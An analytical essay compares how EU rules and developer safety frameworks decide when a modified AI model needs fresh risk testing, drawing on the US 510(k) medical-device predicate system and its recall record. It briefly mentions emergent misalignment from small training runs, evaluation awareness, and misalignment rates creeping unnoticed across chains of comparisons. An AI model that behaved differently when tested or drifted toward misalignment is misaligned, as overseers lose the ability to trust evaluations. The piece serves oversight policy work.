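A developer needs to compare two models only if the rules count them as separate models. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission counts a model from the start of its large pretraining run and treats any later development by the same company as part of the same model. Under that definition, adding months of reinforcement learning doesn't create a new model, though it could still require an updated report.

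According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations. The rule is meant to spare small companies paperwork, and it would be a poor measure of how alike two models are. For example, training that uses a tiny fraction of that compute can cause emergent misalignment.

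### What makes a developer test again?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) ties new risk analyses to elapsed time and measured capability. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models. Between reports, it will publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

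If Anthropic replaced a model with one that was no more capable but had been trained very differently, the release alone wouldn't trigger a separate analysis, and the next Risk Report could be up to six months away. The rule for models in internal use suits this case better because it depends on risk instead of capability. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed.

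Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". The policy doesn't define "similar", so each grouping has to be judged by the justification given for it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers new frontier models for public release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and changes in deployment that make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. It covers incremental updates and *distilled* models, which learn from another model's outputs, only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. By default, therefore, OpenAI assumes that such a model resembles the one it came from. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 similarly calls for a new assessment of later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

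Earlier frameworks relied more on compute. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with gains in how efficiently developers use it. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. These rules are easy to apply, but a change in training that takes little compute can go untested until the next round.

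Anthropic has also changed how it uses the results. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were far enough below set thresholds. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that structure, and the policy now relies more on written arguments about risk. This gives analysts room to consider a new training method, but a careless analyst could also ignore it.

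A trigger also achieves little if the developer responds by only repeating its existing tests. For instance, running OpenAI's older evaluations more often would probably not have caught the novel failures of its model for long-running tasks.

### The record for medical devices

Rules about similar AI models are too new to have a track record, but the United States has used a comparable rule for medical devices since 1976. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can show that a new device is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, an earlier device legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. Any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must then show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

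Devices sold before the 1976 law could serve as predicates without having passed a modern review. The EU Code makes a similar allowance for AI models on the market before July 2025.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) studied devices cleared under 510(k) that later had a Class I recall, the most serious type. Of the 127 devices with identifiable predicates, 56 had a predicate that also had a Class I recall. In a matched comparison, devices based on recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later, with a 95 percent interval from 3.6 to 11.4.

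If anything, this suggests that the devices really were alike and that faults passed from one to the next, as they did among Millikan's Valiants, so comparing a device with its predecessor may still be useful. The problem was that a manufacturer could use a predecessor's approval as evidence of safety even after a recall had given good reason to doubt it. American law excludes a predicate if the regulator has removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it, but not if the manufacturer recalled it voluntarily.

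Part of the difference in risk may arise because some types of device are more dangerous than others, and matching may not fully correct for this. Some recalls also result from manufacturing mistakes unrelated to the design.

The EU Code is stricter on this point. If a reference model loses its status, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months is still a long time in AI development, since Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 two months apart.

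### How small differences add up

A can be much like B, and B much like C, while A and C differ a great deal. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the claims of equivalence behind a hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010. The chain ran through 95 devices and more than five decades. The regulator had cleared the implant without requiring a clinical trial.

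The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose a model fails 2 percent of the tasks in an alignment test, and each of its next twelve successors fails half a percentage point more often than the one before, so the last fails 8 percent. If testers give each model 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the first two models is about 0.7 points, too large to reliably detect a rise of half a point. Testers who compared each model only with its predecessor could honestly report no clear change at every step. Comparing the twelfth successor with the original would reveal the rise, because the difference of 6 points is about six times its standard error.

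Under the Code, a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one, as long as its developer has completed the assessment process and filed the report. The limit on benchmark scores slows any growth in capability along such a chain, but alignment scores have no matching limit. Regulators could fix this by also requiring a comparison with the last model that had a full independent evaluation.

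The comparison with medical devices is weak in several ways. Two hip implants with nearly the same design will usually wear in similar ways, whereas a little extra training can change an AI model's behaviour in many unrelated settings. An implant also has nothing like evaluation awareness. And Kadakia and colleagues could study the device rule only because the regulator publishes its clearances and recalls. To do the same for AI, researchers would need to know which reference model each developer relied on, which the Code requires developers to tell the AI Office but not the public.
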